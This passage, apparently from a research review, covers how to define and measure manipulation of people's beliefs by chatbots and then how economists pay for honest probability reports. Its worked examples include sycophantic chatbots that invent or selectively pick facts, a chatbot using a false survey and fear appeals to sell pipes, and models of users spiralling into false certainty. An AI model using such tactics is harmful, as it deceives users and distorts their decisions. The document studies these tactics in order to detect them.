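A reference update also depends on how much someone should trust the source. Leila had no way of knowing that the survey was made up. If she was certain that the chatbot was honest, 0.75 was the right credence for her to adopt. If she thought there was an even chance that it had invented the survey, she should have averaged 0.25 and 0.75 and moved to 0.5. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) points out that a person who distrusts information in this way can still be fully Bayesian, although she updates differently from someone who takes the information at face value.

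So there are two possible references: what the message justified given what Leila knew about the chatbot, and what it justified given how the chatbot actually produced it. If she had good reason to trust the chatbot, the false statistic has an excess of 0 by the first reference and 2.20 by the second. The first tests her reasoning. The second is more useful for defining manipulation, because by the first, someone could lie without it counting as manipulation as long as the listener had good reason to trust them.

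People also misjudge evidence when nobody is manipulating them. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 known strengths and found that they overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. According to their fitted curve, evidence that should move someone from 0.5 to 0.95 typically moves them only to about 0.88, while evidence that justifies 0.52 moves them to about 0.53. A chatbot that leaves people at exactly 0.95 may therefore have moved them further than the evidence alone would have. Researchers can measure this extra influence by giving another group the same evidence in neutral form and comparing how far each group ends up above or below the credence the evidence justifies.

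### Sycophantic chatbots and the 99% threshold

Some definitions follow a credence through a whole conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user talking to a *sycophantic* chatbot, one that tends to agree with whatever the user says. In each round:

1. The user voices an opinion for or against a claim that is in fact false. The higher her credence in the claim, the more likely she is to voice support for it.
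2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim and a 60% chance of opposing it. If the claim were true, these chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it picks whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random.

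A *catastrophic delusional spiral* occurs if

credence in the false claim ≥ 1 − ε at some point within T rounds

The simulations use ε = 0.01 and T = 100, so the user's credence has to reach 99% within 100 rounds. She starts at 50% and gives each message a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so she reaches 99% once supporting messages outnumber opposing ones by 12.

Spirals almost never happened in 10,000 simulated conversations with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). They happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always flattered (π = 1), and even π = 0.1 raised the rate significantly. Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts made spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which true facts to mention.

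A short calculation shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose a user states the false claim 25 times to a chatbot that always flatters but never invents facts. It reports an opposing fact only when both of its facts oppose the claim, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). On average, she hears 16 supporting facts and 9 opposing ones. She treats each as a random pick, so a supporting fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 and an opposing one divides them by 1.5. The seven extra supporting facts raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.94.

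Someone who knew how the chatbot chose its facts would interpret the same messages differently. A supporting fact would appear 84% of the time if the claim were true and 64% of the time if it were false, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.31. An opposing fact is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2.25 against the claim, because the chatbot reports one only when it has no supporting fact. After the same 25 messages, this person's credence in the claim should be about 0.05.

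So the reference update for selective facts depends on whether it accounts for the selection. If it takes each fact at face value, the user did nothing wrong and her excess is 0. If it accounts for the selection, she should have moved in the opposite direction, and her only mistake was her assumption about the chatbot.

Warning users helps but doesn't solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. She spirals much less often, but sycophancy still significantly raises her rate of spiraling when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the sycophancy becomes easier to detect. A chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous to this user than one that could invent them, probably because careful selection is harder to detect than invention.

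The threshold definition needs a credence after every round, and it has two limitations. A few users reach the threshold by chance even with an impartial chatbot, so one person's spiral doesn't show that the chatbot was sycophantic, although a higher rate across many users does. The 99% figure is also chosen for convenience. Chandra and colleagues think of it as the point at which someone might act dangerously, such as by cancelling a vaccination appointment, but many people would do that with much less confidence. Leila, for example, is initially willing to buy new pipes at any credence above 0.4.

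Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a chatbot that produces examples as if the user's current guess were right. Suppose 100 people each have a credence of 0.7 in one rule and 0.3 in another. About 70 of them guess the first rule and about 30 guess the second, and each person sees examples that fit their guess. If this continues, about 70 people become nearly certain of the first rule and about 30 nearly certain of the second. The average credence in the first rule is still 0.7, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

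They also had 557 people try to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 with an AI's help. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

This confidence measure is close to a credence, because each rule was either right or wrong and people rated how likely theirs was to be correct, from 0 ("Certainly Incorrect") to 100 ("Certainly Correct"). But people could change their guess between rounds, so a rise in confidence may not be a change in one credence. Someone who was 60% sure of "numbers increasing by two" and later 80% sure of "even numbers in order" gave credences for two different rules.

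### Influence that leaves the average belief unchanged

Even a fully informed listener can be open to influence of this kind. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, the judge's credence in guilt is 0.3 and she acquits everyone.

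The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result honestly. His best choice is one that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's credence in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
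| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

At a credence of 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%, although she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Her average credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before.

If a Bayesian judge has the right prior and understands how the evidence arises, her average credence after seeing it equals her credence before. The prosecutor can control only how her credences spread around that average, so he makes her credence land exactly at the threshold for conviction as often as possible.

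Mean belief change doesn't capture this influence, and neither does the reference update, because all of the judge's credences are justified. To detect it, a researcher would need the whole distribution of credences and the threshold at which the judge acts. Even then, it isn't obvious that the prosecutor harmed her. She makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100 with his investigation, and she would also have been right in 70 by acquitting everyone. A thorough investigation would have made her right every time. She is therefore worse off than with a thorough investigation, but no worse off than with none. The 30 innocent people she convicts would have been better off in either case.

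A chatbot could do something similar by choosing which test to recommend. It might suggest a water test that never misses lead pipes but often gives false alarms, and then report every result truthfully.

### Testing whether beliefs move too much

A reference update requires a likelihood ratio for the evidence, but *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a test that needs only a series of credences. A Bayesian changes her mind because she is learning something, so large changes should, on average, come with a matching fall in uncertainty.

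They measure the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a Bayesian,

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a credence moves from p to q in one step. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

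A Bayesian's q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true at every later step, so the total also averages zero.

The judge passes this test. With probability 0.6 her credence moves from 0.3 to 0.5, and with probability 0.4 it moves to 0, so her expected movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. Her uncertainty starts at 0.21 and falls to an average of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is also a reduction of 0.06. The test detects faulty updating, which the prosecutor's method doesn't rely on.

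One person's path is almost no evidence of whether she updates correctly, because a Bayesian's movement equals her reduction in uncertainty only on average. Take a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and receives two signals that are each right 75% of the time. If the signals conflict, she goes to 0.75 or 0.25 and back to 0.5, with a movement of 0.125 and no reduction in uncertainty. If they agree, she reaches 0.9 or 0.1, with a movement of 0.085 and a reduction of 0.16. The two quantities differ in both cases, even though she updates correctly.

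A single path of credences is suspicious only if its total movement is extremely large. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07. Someone who swings from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and back to 0.5 has a total movement of only 0.68. A single path with little movement is never suspicious, because some kinds of evidence justify a long series of tiny steps.

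Testing more people doesn't necessarily help, because the average is over the evidence that someone might have received. If 1,000 people in Leila's position all learned of the same positive result and moved from 0.25 to 0.75, each would have a movement of 0.25 and no reduction in uncertainty. They would all fail the test despite updating perfectly. Researchers need many separate claims with independent evidence.

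The test also can't detect errors in a step that starts at exactly 0.5, where 2p − 1 is zero. If a chatbot used invented evidence to move everyone from 0.5 to 0.9, movement and uncertainty reduction would both be 0.16. This is a serious weakness for persuasion experiments, which often recruit undecided people.

Careless answers cause the opposite problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied the test to AI agents, explains that random error with variance σ² in the reported credences adds 2σ² to the excess movement at every step. If people's answers have a typical error of 0.1, ten steps add 0.2, nearly as much as the 0.25 of movement that a Bayesian starting at 0.5 would need to become certain.

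Finally, a failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction, even though the forecasting project involved no deliberate attempt to manipulate them. As with the reference update, researchers need a comparison group to learn what the persuader added.

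### Comparison with the preferences a person would have had

The fear appeal didn't change Leila's credence, so detecting it requires a definition that covers preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide one. They use θ for a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what an AI does. An AI influences the person if

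P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … with the AI) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … if the AI does nothing)

The right-hand side is how the person would probably have changed anyway. In their 2023 survey of definitions, Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without being manipulated, and often for the better, so a simpler definition that compared people with their earlier selves could mistake ordinary change for manipulation.

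Influence in this sense isn't always bad, since teachers and therapists influence people too. The 2024 paper therefore adds a test of whether an AI's behaviour is *unambiguously desirable*:

expected value with the AI ≥ expected value if the AI does nothing, judged by every θ the person could come to have

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. The first one is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth +100. An AI that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if the interaction lasts at least three rounds. The original Bob objects to this, so it isn't clearly desirable. But the same numbers could describe a man who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics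 can't always determine which influence is legitimate.

For measurement, the greater problem is that θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Suppose we judge the true test by every θ Leila could have. Before the test, with a credence of 0.25, she values the purchase at £1,250 − £2,000 = −£750. After it, she values the purchase at £3,750 − £2,000 = £1,750. The earlier Leila objects, so helping her to a sound decision isn't unambiguously desirable. This is absurd, since she objects only because she hasn't seen the test result. If θ contains only what she cares about, avoiding lead is worth £5,000 to her both before and after the test, and the objection disappears. The fear appeal still fails, because someone who values avoiding lead at £5,000 wouldn't want to pay for the pipes at a credence of 0.25.

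A researcher who uses this definition should therefore record preferences or evaluative attitudes separately from credences. Measuring only support for buying new pipes wouldn't be enough, because support combines the two, as in the expectancy-value model. The baseline is easier to obtain because a control group provides it, though only as an average across people.

### Definitions by process

Definitions based on how the influence works don't require measuring a change in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in people's judgement, often covertly. In their 2023 survey, Carroll and colleagues discuss *covertness*, the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them, and *intent*, which they attribute to an AI if its behaviour appears to result from planning toward a goal.

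Under this kind of definition, a failed attempt can still be manipulation. If Leila hadn't trusted the false statistic and her credence had stayed at 0.25, every outcome score would be zero, but the chatbot would have behaved just as badly.

Both features are hard to measure. Researchers could ask Leila whether she noticed the chatbot trying to frighten her, but the question might put the idea in her head. To test for intent, they could change the chatbot's goal. If it stopped bringing up brain damage when it no longer had pipes to sell, that would suggest it had raised the topic to make a sale. If it carried on, it might have picked up the habit from its training data.

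Shen and colleagues found that existing methods can identify manipulative tactics in a conversation, but the tactics they identify don't correlate with how far people's ratings move. Researchers therefore can't estimate effects by counting tactics, or infer tactics from a large effect. This doesn't refute definitions of manipulation based on process, since manipulation can fail and honest argument can persuade.

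Some definitions combine the two approaches. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) requires intent, concealment and a change of belief. It defines a change of belief as the strength of an argument in the target's mind crossing a threshold. In the paper's example, a chatbot encourages a man who says his purpose is to assassinate the Queen, and the threshold is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strengths depend on which arguments support or attack each other. They aren't probabilities, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to them.

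This framework also defines concealment narrowly. The target must follow each step of a chain of arguments without seeing that the first step bears on the conclusion. The false statistic would be a lie but not concealment, because Leila can see how a survey of her building bears on her pipes, and she may see how the selective facts do too. The true test involves no concealment, and the fear appeal doesn't change her belief about the pipes. So none of her four conversations clearly counts as manipulation under this definition.

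### The four conversations compared

The next table applies the other definitions to Leila's conversations, assuming that her pipes are copper and that the chatbot knew this in every case except the true test, where it trusted the result.

| Definition | True test | False statistic | Fear appeal | Selective facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, with belief inferred from action | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
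| Belief misalignment above zero | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credence above the reference update | No | Yes | No | Only if the reference allows for the selection |
| Credence of 99% in a false claim | No | No | No | No |
| Preferences differ from what they would have been | No | No | Yes | No |
| Covert influence | No | Yes | If she doesn't notice the tactic | Yes |

The answers depend heavily on the assumption about the pipes. If they are lead, none of the conversations count as manipulation under the first two definitions. A researcher could still apply the first definition to a different proposition, such as "a survey found lead in 75% of the flats", which is false whatever the pipes are made of.

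No single credence-based definition identifies the fear appeal, and the definition based on preferences identifies nothing else. Someone who thinks that both the false statistic and the fear appeal are manipulation needs to measure at least two variables, or to use a process definition and accept the difficulty of showing what Leila noticed. The definitions and tests have the following requirements:

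| Definition or test | Variable to record | What else the researcher needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, with belief inferred from action | What the person does, and would do if she knew the answer | The truth, and the AI's intent and beliefs |
| Belief misalignment | Credences before and after | The truth |
| Reference update | Credences before and after | The likelihood ratio, including how the AI selected the evidence |
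| Delusional spiral | Credence after every round | The truth |
| Bayesian persuasion | The distribution of credences | The credence at which the person acts |
| Movement test | Series of credences about many claims | How much random error the answers contain |
| Influence on preferences | Preferences or evaluative attitudes | How they would have changed without the AI |
| Covertness and intent | None | What the person noticed and what the AI was aiming for |
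| Threshold, intent and concealment | Strength of belief on a graded scale | The AI's intent, and which connections the person sees |

An agreement rating isn't the natural variable for any of these definitions. It could replace a credence only if researchers had a reliable way to convert ratings into credences.

### A biased user or a different world

Even perfectly measured credences wouldn't always show whether someone reasoned badly. Suppose Leila's credence rises from 0.25 to 0.75. She may have heard evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 and weighed it correctly, or heard evidence with a ratio of 3 and given it twice the weight it deserved, since doubling the logarithm of 3 gives the logarithm of 9.

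Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a more general result about people's choices. They model a user who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose Omar often follows a chatbot's restaurant tips. Only 40% of the meals are good, but he remembers a third of the bad ones as good, so he remembers 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 60% of them as good. Another user has no such bias, and 60% of his meals are good. If the two men start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, their choices will follow the same probability distribution. An observer who sees only their choices can only guess which man is biased, however long they watch.

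The theorem is about actions, but in this example asking the men for their credences wouldn't help either. Both experience the same mixture of apparent successes and failures, so they would report the same credences, on average and over time. The observer needs to know how good the meals really were. Similarly, researchers in a persuasion study can't tell from a change in credence whether an update was faulty unless they also know how strong the evidence was.

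Biechy and colleagues' remedy is for the observer to intervene by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon the option, but a user with strong *confirmation bias*, who dismisses results that contradict what he already thinks, will keep choosing it. If the biased user is confident enough at the start, the observer can make the error in distinguishing the two types as small as he likes by extending the series of failures.

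This doesn't work for every bias. Suppose Omar instead forgets some of the good meals but remembers every bad one correctly. A series of bad meals looks the same to him as to an unbiased user, so it can't reveal his bias. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

More optimistic results depend on the observer knowing more from the start. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) estimated the memory limits of simulated agents from fewer than 100 observed steps in a maze, but its method assumes that the observer already knows the maze and the general way the agents forget. The result is consistent with Biechy and colleagues' theorem, which concerns an observer who doesn't know what the world is like.

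Persuasion researchers could intervene more gently by first giving each person evidence of known strength, such as balls drawn from an urn whose possible contents they have explained. If Leila also treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as 9 in that task, the chatbot may not be responsible for her overreaction to its argument. But she might weigh balls and arguments differently, and Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's results suggest she would need to see evidence of several strengths.

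Leila's tendency to overreact to small studies doesn't automatically excuse the chatbot either. If the chatbot noticed this tendency and showed her one small study after another, it would be exploiting a vulnerability in her judgement. Subtracting her usual overreaction from the result would then remove the effect that some process definitions count as manipulation.

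## Payments that reward honest probability reports

To compare a person's credence with the truth or with a reference update, researchers first have to get the person to state it. People may answer carelessly or give a number that makes them look sensible. Economists try to prevent this with payments that make honest reporting the person's best choice, a procedure they call *incentive-compatible*. The mathematics behind the payments is sound, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether the payments improve people's answers.

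### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* sets a person's payment by comparing the probability they reported with what happened. Suppose Hana has a credence of 0.7 that the trial of social media and attention will find the predicted difference. A researcher offers her £10 minus a penalty that depends on how far her report r is from the outcome.

The obvious penalty is the distance itself, which is 1 − r if the claim is true and r if it is false. Hana expects a penalty of

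0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r

Her expected penalty falls as r rises, so she should report 1. That gives her an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 if she honestly reports 0.7. Under this *linear* rule, everyone with a credence above 0.5 does best by reporting 1 and everyone below 0.5 by reporting 0, so the researcher learns only which side of 0.5 each person's credence is on.

The *quadratic* rule, also called the Brier rule, squares the distance. Hana's expected penalty becomes

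0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

The slope of this expression is 2r − 1.4, which is zero at r = 0.7. It is negative below that and positive above, so the expected penalty is smallest at her true credence. For any credence p, the expected penalty can be rearranged as

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Hana can't affect the first part, which is the uncertainty in her own credence. The second part is the cost of misreporting, which is zero only if r = p. The quadratic rule is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, which means that people's expected reward is highest when they report their credence.

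The *logarithmic* rule is also proper. The penalty is −ln(r) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − r) if it is false. The slope of Hana's expected penalty is −0.7/r + 0.3/(1 − r), which is again zero at 0.7. Her expected penalties under the three rules are:

| Hana's report | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
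| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Someone who reports 0.99 for a false claim gets a penalty of 4.6, someone who reports 0.999 gets 6.9, and someone who reports 1 gets an infinite penalty, which researchers can't collect. They can avoid this by accepting only reports between 0.01 and 0.99, but then people who are more certain than that can't report honestly.

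The quadratic penalty never exceeds 1, but it gives people who are nearly certain little incentive not to report certainty. If a full penalty costs £10, a person with a credence of 0.99 who reports 1 loses, on average, only a tenth of a penny more than if they had reported 0.99. This is a weakness for a study of delusional spirals, where the researcher wants to know whether someone has reached 99%.

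There are infinitely many other proper rules. Healy (2026) explains them in the lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods* by treating each possible report as a bet. The expected payment from each bet, plotted against the person's credence, is a straight line. A rule is proper if, at every credence, no line is higher than the one for the honest report. Under the quadratic rule, each line touches a U-shaped curve where the credence equals the report. Under the linear rule, the line for 0 is highest at credences below 0.5, the line for 1 is highest at credences above 0.5, and all the lines meet at 0.5.

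### Why risk aversion matters

These calculations assume that Hana wants as much money as possible on average. Many people would accept a slightly lower average to avoid a bad result, and the quadratic rule lets them do this by misreporting.

If Hana reports 0.7 and a full penalty costs £10, she gets £9.10 if the claim is true and £5.10 if it is false. If she reports 0.65, she gets about £8.78 or £5.78. Her average payment falls by only 2.5p, and her lower payment rises by about 68p.

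Suppose the value of money to her is its square root, so that £9 is worth three times as much as £1. She then chooses r to maximise

0.7√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3√(1 − r²)

Her best report is about 0.65. If her credence were 0.9, she would report about 0.83. If it were 0.5, she would report 0.5, because the two outcomes would be equally likely and that report would pay the same for either. Risk aversion therefore pulls reports toward 0.5.

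The square root makes Hana very cautious about small amounts because it is applied only to the payment and leaves out her other money. If she applied it to the payment plus £1,000 of savings, she would report 0.6996, a difference too small to notice. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, suggested keeping payments small for this reason. But people are often cautious even about small amounts. Researchers can also measure each person's attitude to risk with separate questions and correct the report afterwards, but the result then depends on those answers too.

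### Paying in chances of a prize

Savage also suggested paying people in chances of winning a prize. Economists now usually do this with the *binarized scoring rule*, which Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, developed in a general form. With a £10 prize and a quadratic penalty, it works as follows:

1. Hana reports a probability, such as 0.7.
2. When the trial ends, the researcher calculates her squared error. This is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.
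3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. Hana wins the £10 if the number is larger than her error, and otherwise gets nothing.

Her chance of winning is 91% if the claim is true and 51% if it is false. Given her credence, her overall chance is 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51% = 79%. No other report gives her a higher chance, because the chance of winning is 1 minus the quadratic penalty.

Hana can now receive only £10 or nothing. However cautious she is about money, she prefers £10 to nothing, so she should want the highest possible chance of getting it. She can't trade a slightly lower average payment for a safer one, because the amounts are fixed.

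Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result with a different group of people using each rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found evidence that paying in chances makes people behave as if they were neutral about risk.

The rule still assumes that Hana combines her credence in the claim with the computer's random draw into one overall chance of winning. Healy calls this *subjective-objective reduction*. Someone who doesn't combine them might look only at the chance of winning under each trial result. If Hana reports 0.5, she has a 75% chance of winning whatever the trial finds, and she may prefer that security even though an honest report gives her a higher overall chance of 79%.

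### Comparing a claim with a lottery

The *crossover method* avoids this assumption by having people choose between a bet on the claim and a lottery with a known chance. It adapts a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised for finding out what people would pay for something, so economists also call it the BDM method. Edi Karni analysed two versions of it for probabilities in 2009. The version that is easiest to follow uses a list:

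1. The researcher shows Hana 100 rows. In every row, option A pays £10 if the trial finds the difference. Option B pays £10 with a chance of 1% in row 1, 2% in row 2, and so on up to 100%.
2. Hana chooses the last row in which she wants option A. In later rows, she gets option B.
3. A computer picks one row at random, and she receives the option she chose there.

With a credence of 0.7, Hana should choose row 70. If she chooses row 80 and the computer picks row 75, she gets a bet she thinks has a 70% chance of winning instead of a lottery with a 75% chance. If she chooses row 60 and the computer picks row 65, she gets a lottery with a 65% chance instead of the bet, which she thinks has a 70% chance. Misreporting never gets her a better option, and in some rows it gets her a worse one.

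In the shorter version, Hana states a number, and a computer draws a random chance between 0% and 100%. If that chance is above her number, she plays a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, she gets the bet.

The method requires only that people prefer the better option in each row. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel show that, under a mild assumption, anyone who would report honestly under every version of the binarized quadratic rule would also report honestly on the list. The reverse isn't true, so the list works for more kinds of people.

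The list, however, gives Hana a weaker incentive to report honestly. If she misreports by d, her chance of winning falls by d² under the binarized rule but only by d²/2 with the list. Misreporting by ten percentage points costs her 10p on average under the binarized rule and 5p with the list.

How the choice is presented can also affect accuracy. In Karni's *clock* version, the chance of winning the lottery rises steadily, and people stop the clock when they would rather have the lottery than the bet. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found that the clock measured beliefs more accurately than asking people to state a number, if enough participants were naive. This was partly because participants were more likely to use their best strategy with the clock.

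### Other stakes in the outcome

Even a well-designed payment can encourage misreporting if the person gains or loses something else when the claim turns out true. The person may *hedge*, which means using the report as insurance against that other loss.

Suppose a friend has promised Hana £20 if the trial finds no difference. She will get that money if the claim is false, so she has reason to make sure she also gets something if it is true. Under the quadratic rule, with the same square-root attitude to money, she reports about 0.79 instead of 0.65, although her credence is 0.7 in both cases.

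Paying in chances doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Hana works for a social media company and expects to lose her job if the trial finds harm, so winning £10 would be worth twice as much to her in that case. Under both the binarized rule and the crossover method, she does best by reporting twice her true odds. Her true odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so she reports odds of about 4.7, which is a probability of 0.82.

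A persuasion study can avoid this problem by measuring the factor by which reported odds change. If a chatbot raises Hana's credence from 0.7 to 0.9, her true odds rise to 9 and she reports odds of 18, or a probability of about 0.95. Both odds have risen by a factor of about 3.9, so the researcher can still work out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the change. The change in percentage points would be misleading, because her report rises by only 12 points when her credence rises by 20. The factor stays correct only if the persuader doesn't change what the prize is worth to her when the claim is true or when it is false. A chatbot that convinces her that her job is safe would change her report without changing her credence in the claim.

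Non-monetary motives can distort probability reports. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* argues that people prefer betting on their own ability over an equally good random bet. In its experiment, this preference made people's crossover reports about themselves (the chance of winning at which they would switch to a random bet) 18% higher than their true beliefs. Non-monetary motives explained at least 68% of what would otherwise have looked like overconfidence.

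A similar preference could affect research on conspiracy theories. Someone who has spent years defending a theory may enjoy betting on it, or may refuse on principle to take a lottery that feels like a bet against it. Their switching point would then be above their credence, and adjusting for attitudes to risk would not correct the difference.

### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

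To check whether a payment leads to honest reports, researchers need to know what people really believe. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) handled this by telling participants the true probability. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh learned that a computer would choose a red or a blue urn, with a 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80% chance of red. They then used a slider to report the probability of red, and the binarized rule gave them a chance of winning $8.

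The researchers told everyone that accurate reporting would maximise their chance of winning. The groups, each of about 60 students, differed in what else they learned about the payment. This table gives the share of reports that didn't match the stated chance:

| What participants learned | All reports | True chance 50% | Other true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning, on screen for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
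| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description of the draw, but no exact chances | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accurate reporting was best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

People who saw the exact chances misreported about twice as often as people who knew only that accuracy was best. When the true chance wasn't 50%, over half of the first group's wrong answers lay between the true chance and 50%, and about a third were too extreme. Risk-averse participants were no more likely than others to misreport.

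People may have moved toward 50% because of the numbers they saw on the screen. If red has an 80% chance, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Someone who doesn't work out the overall chance of winning may think that gaining 15 points if the urn is blue is worth losing five if it is red. But red is four times as likely as blue, so the overall chance falls from 84% to 83%.

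A different proper rule wouldn't remove this temptation. Healy and Kagel point out that under any proper rule, a small change in the report must gain more in the unlikely case than it loses in the likely case, in proportion to the odds. The gain must be four times the loss at a credence of 0.8 and 99 times the loss at 0.99. Otherwise people could do better by reporting something other than their credence. The crossover list at least doesn't display this trade-off.

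Danz and colleagues also gave 162 people the pairs of chances without asking for a probability. When one ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a more evenly balanced pair than the best one. This is good evidence that many people like balanced chances for their own sake.

Another group started with no details but saw their chance of winning after each round. Misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When the true chance wasn't 50%, only about 9% of reports in the last two rounds erred toward 50%, while about 28% were too extreme. These figures fit poorly with Danz and colleagues' interpretation of the rise as further evidence of a pull toward the centre. The feedback seems to have made reports worse without pulling most of them toward 50%.

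The effect can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on confidence in which people compete at adding numbers and estimate their probability of coming first. Among participants who weren't given details of the payment, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of equally successful women. Among those who were, the gap was four points and not statistically significant. However, the groups had only 74 and 68 people, and a difference of this size between the two gaps could be due to chance.

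### Whether the finding holds elsewhere

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull toward the centre by reanalysing the original data. Their reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test this with 140 new participants at a conference but recruited only eight.

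Healy and Kagel collected much more new data and found very little misreporting. Ohio State University students answered questions alone and in pairs that discussed their answers by text chat. In one easy question, 12 of the 20 marbles in a jar were red, so the right answer was 60%. Among students working alone, 96.6% got it right under the binarized rule, 91.7% with the crossover list, and 92.1% when told only that honesty was best.

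The researchers used the chats to look for deliberate misreporting. Pairs using the binarized rule were more likely to experiment with the payment calculator than pairs using the list, but few pairs under either method talked about reporting something they didn't believe. Most errors came from confusion. On a question that required updating on two pieces of evidence, over 90% of the pairs were wrong under every method.

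Healy and Kagel list many differences between their study and the Pittsburgh one, including that their participants typed a number instead of clicking on a slider. Imprecise clicking can't explain the original result, because everyone in Pittsburgh used the same slider and only the information about payment differed. When Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points, people who saw the exact chances were still wrong 40.6% of the time when the true chance wasn't 50%. The slider could still have affected their answers in another way, because the chances on screen changed as people moved it, which may have drawn attention away from the question.

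Healy and Kagel also tried a binarized version of the linear rule, which rewards dishonesty. On the marble question, reporting 100% gave a 60% chance of winning, while honestly reporting 60% gave only a 52% chance. Even so, 89.8% of people working alone gave the honest answer. So honest answers under a proper rule aren't good evidence that the payment caused the honesty, since most people were honest even when it lowered their chance of winning.

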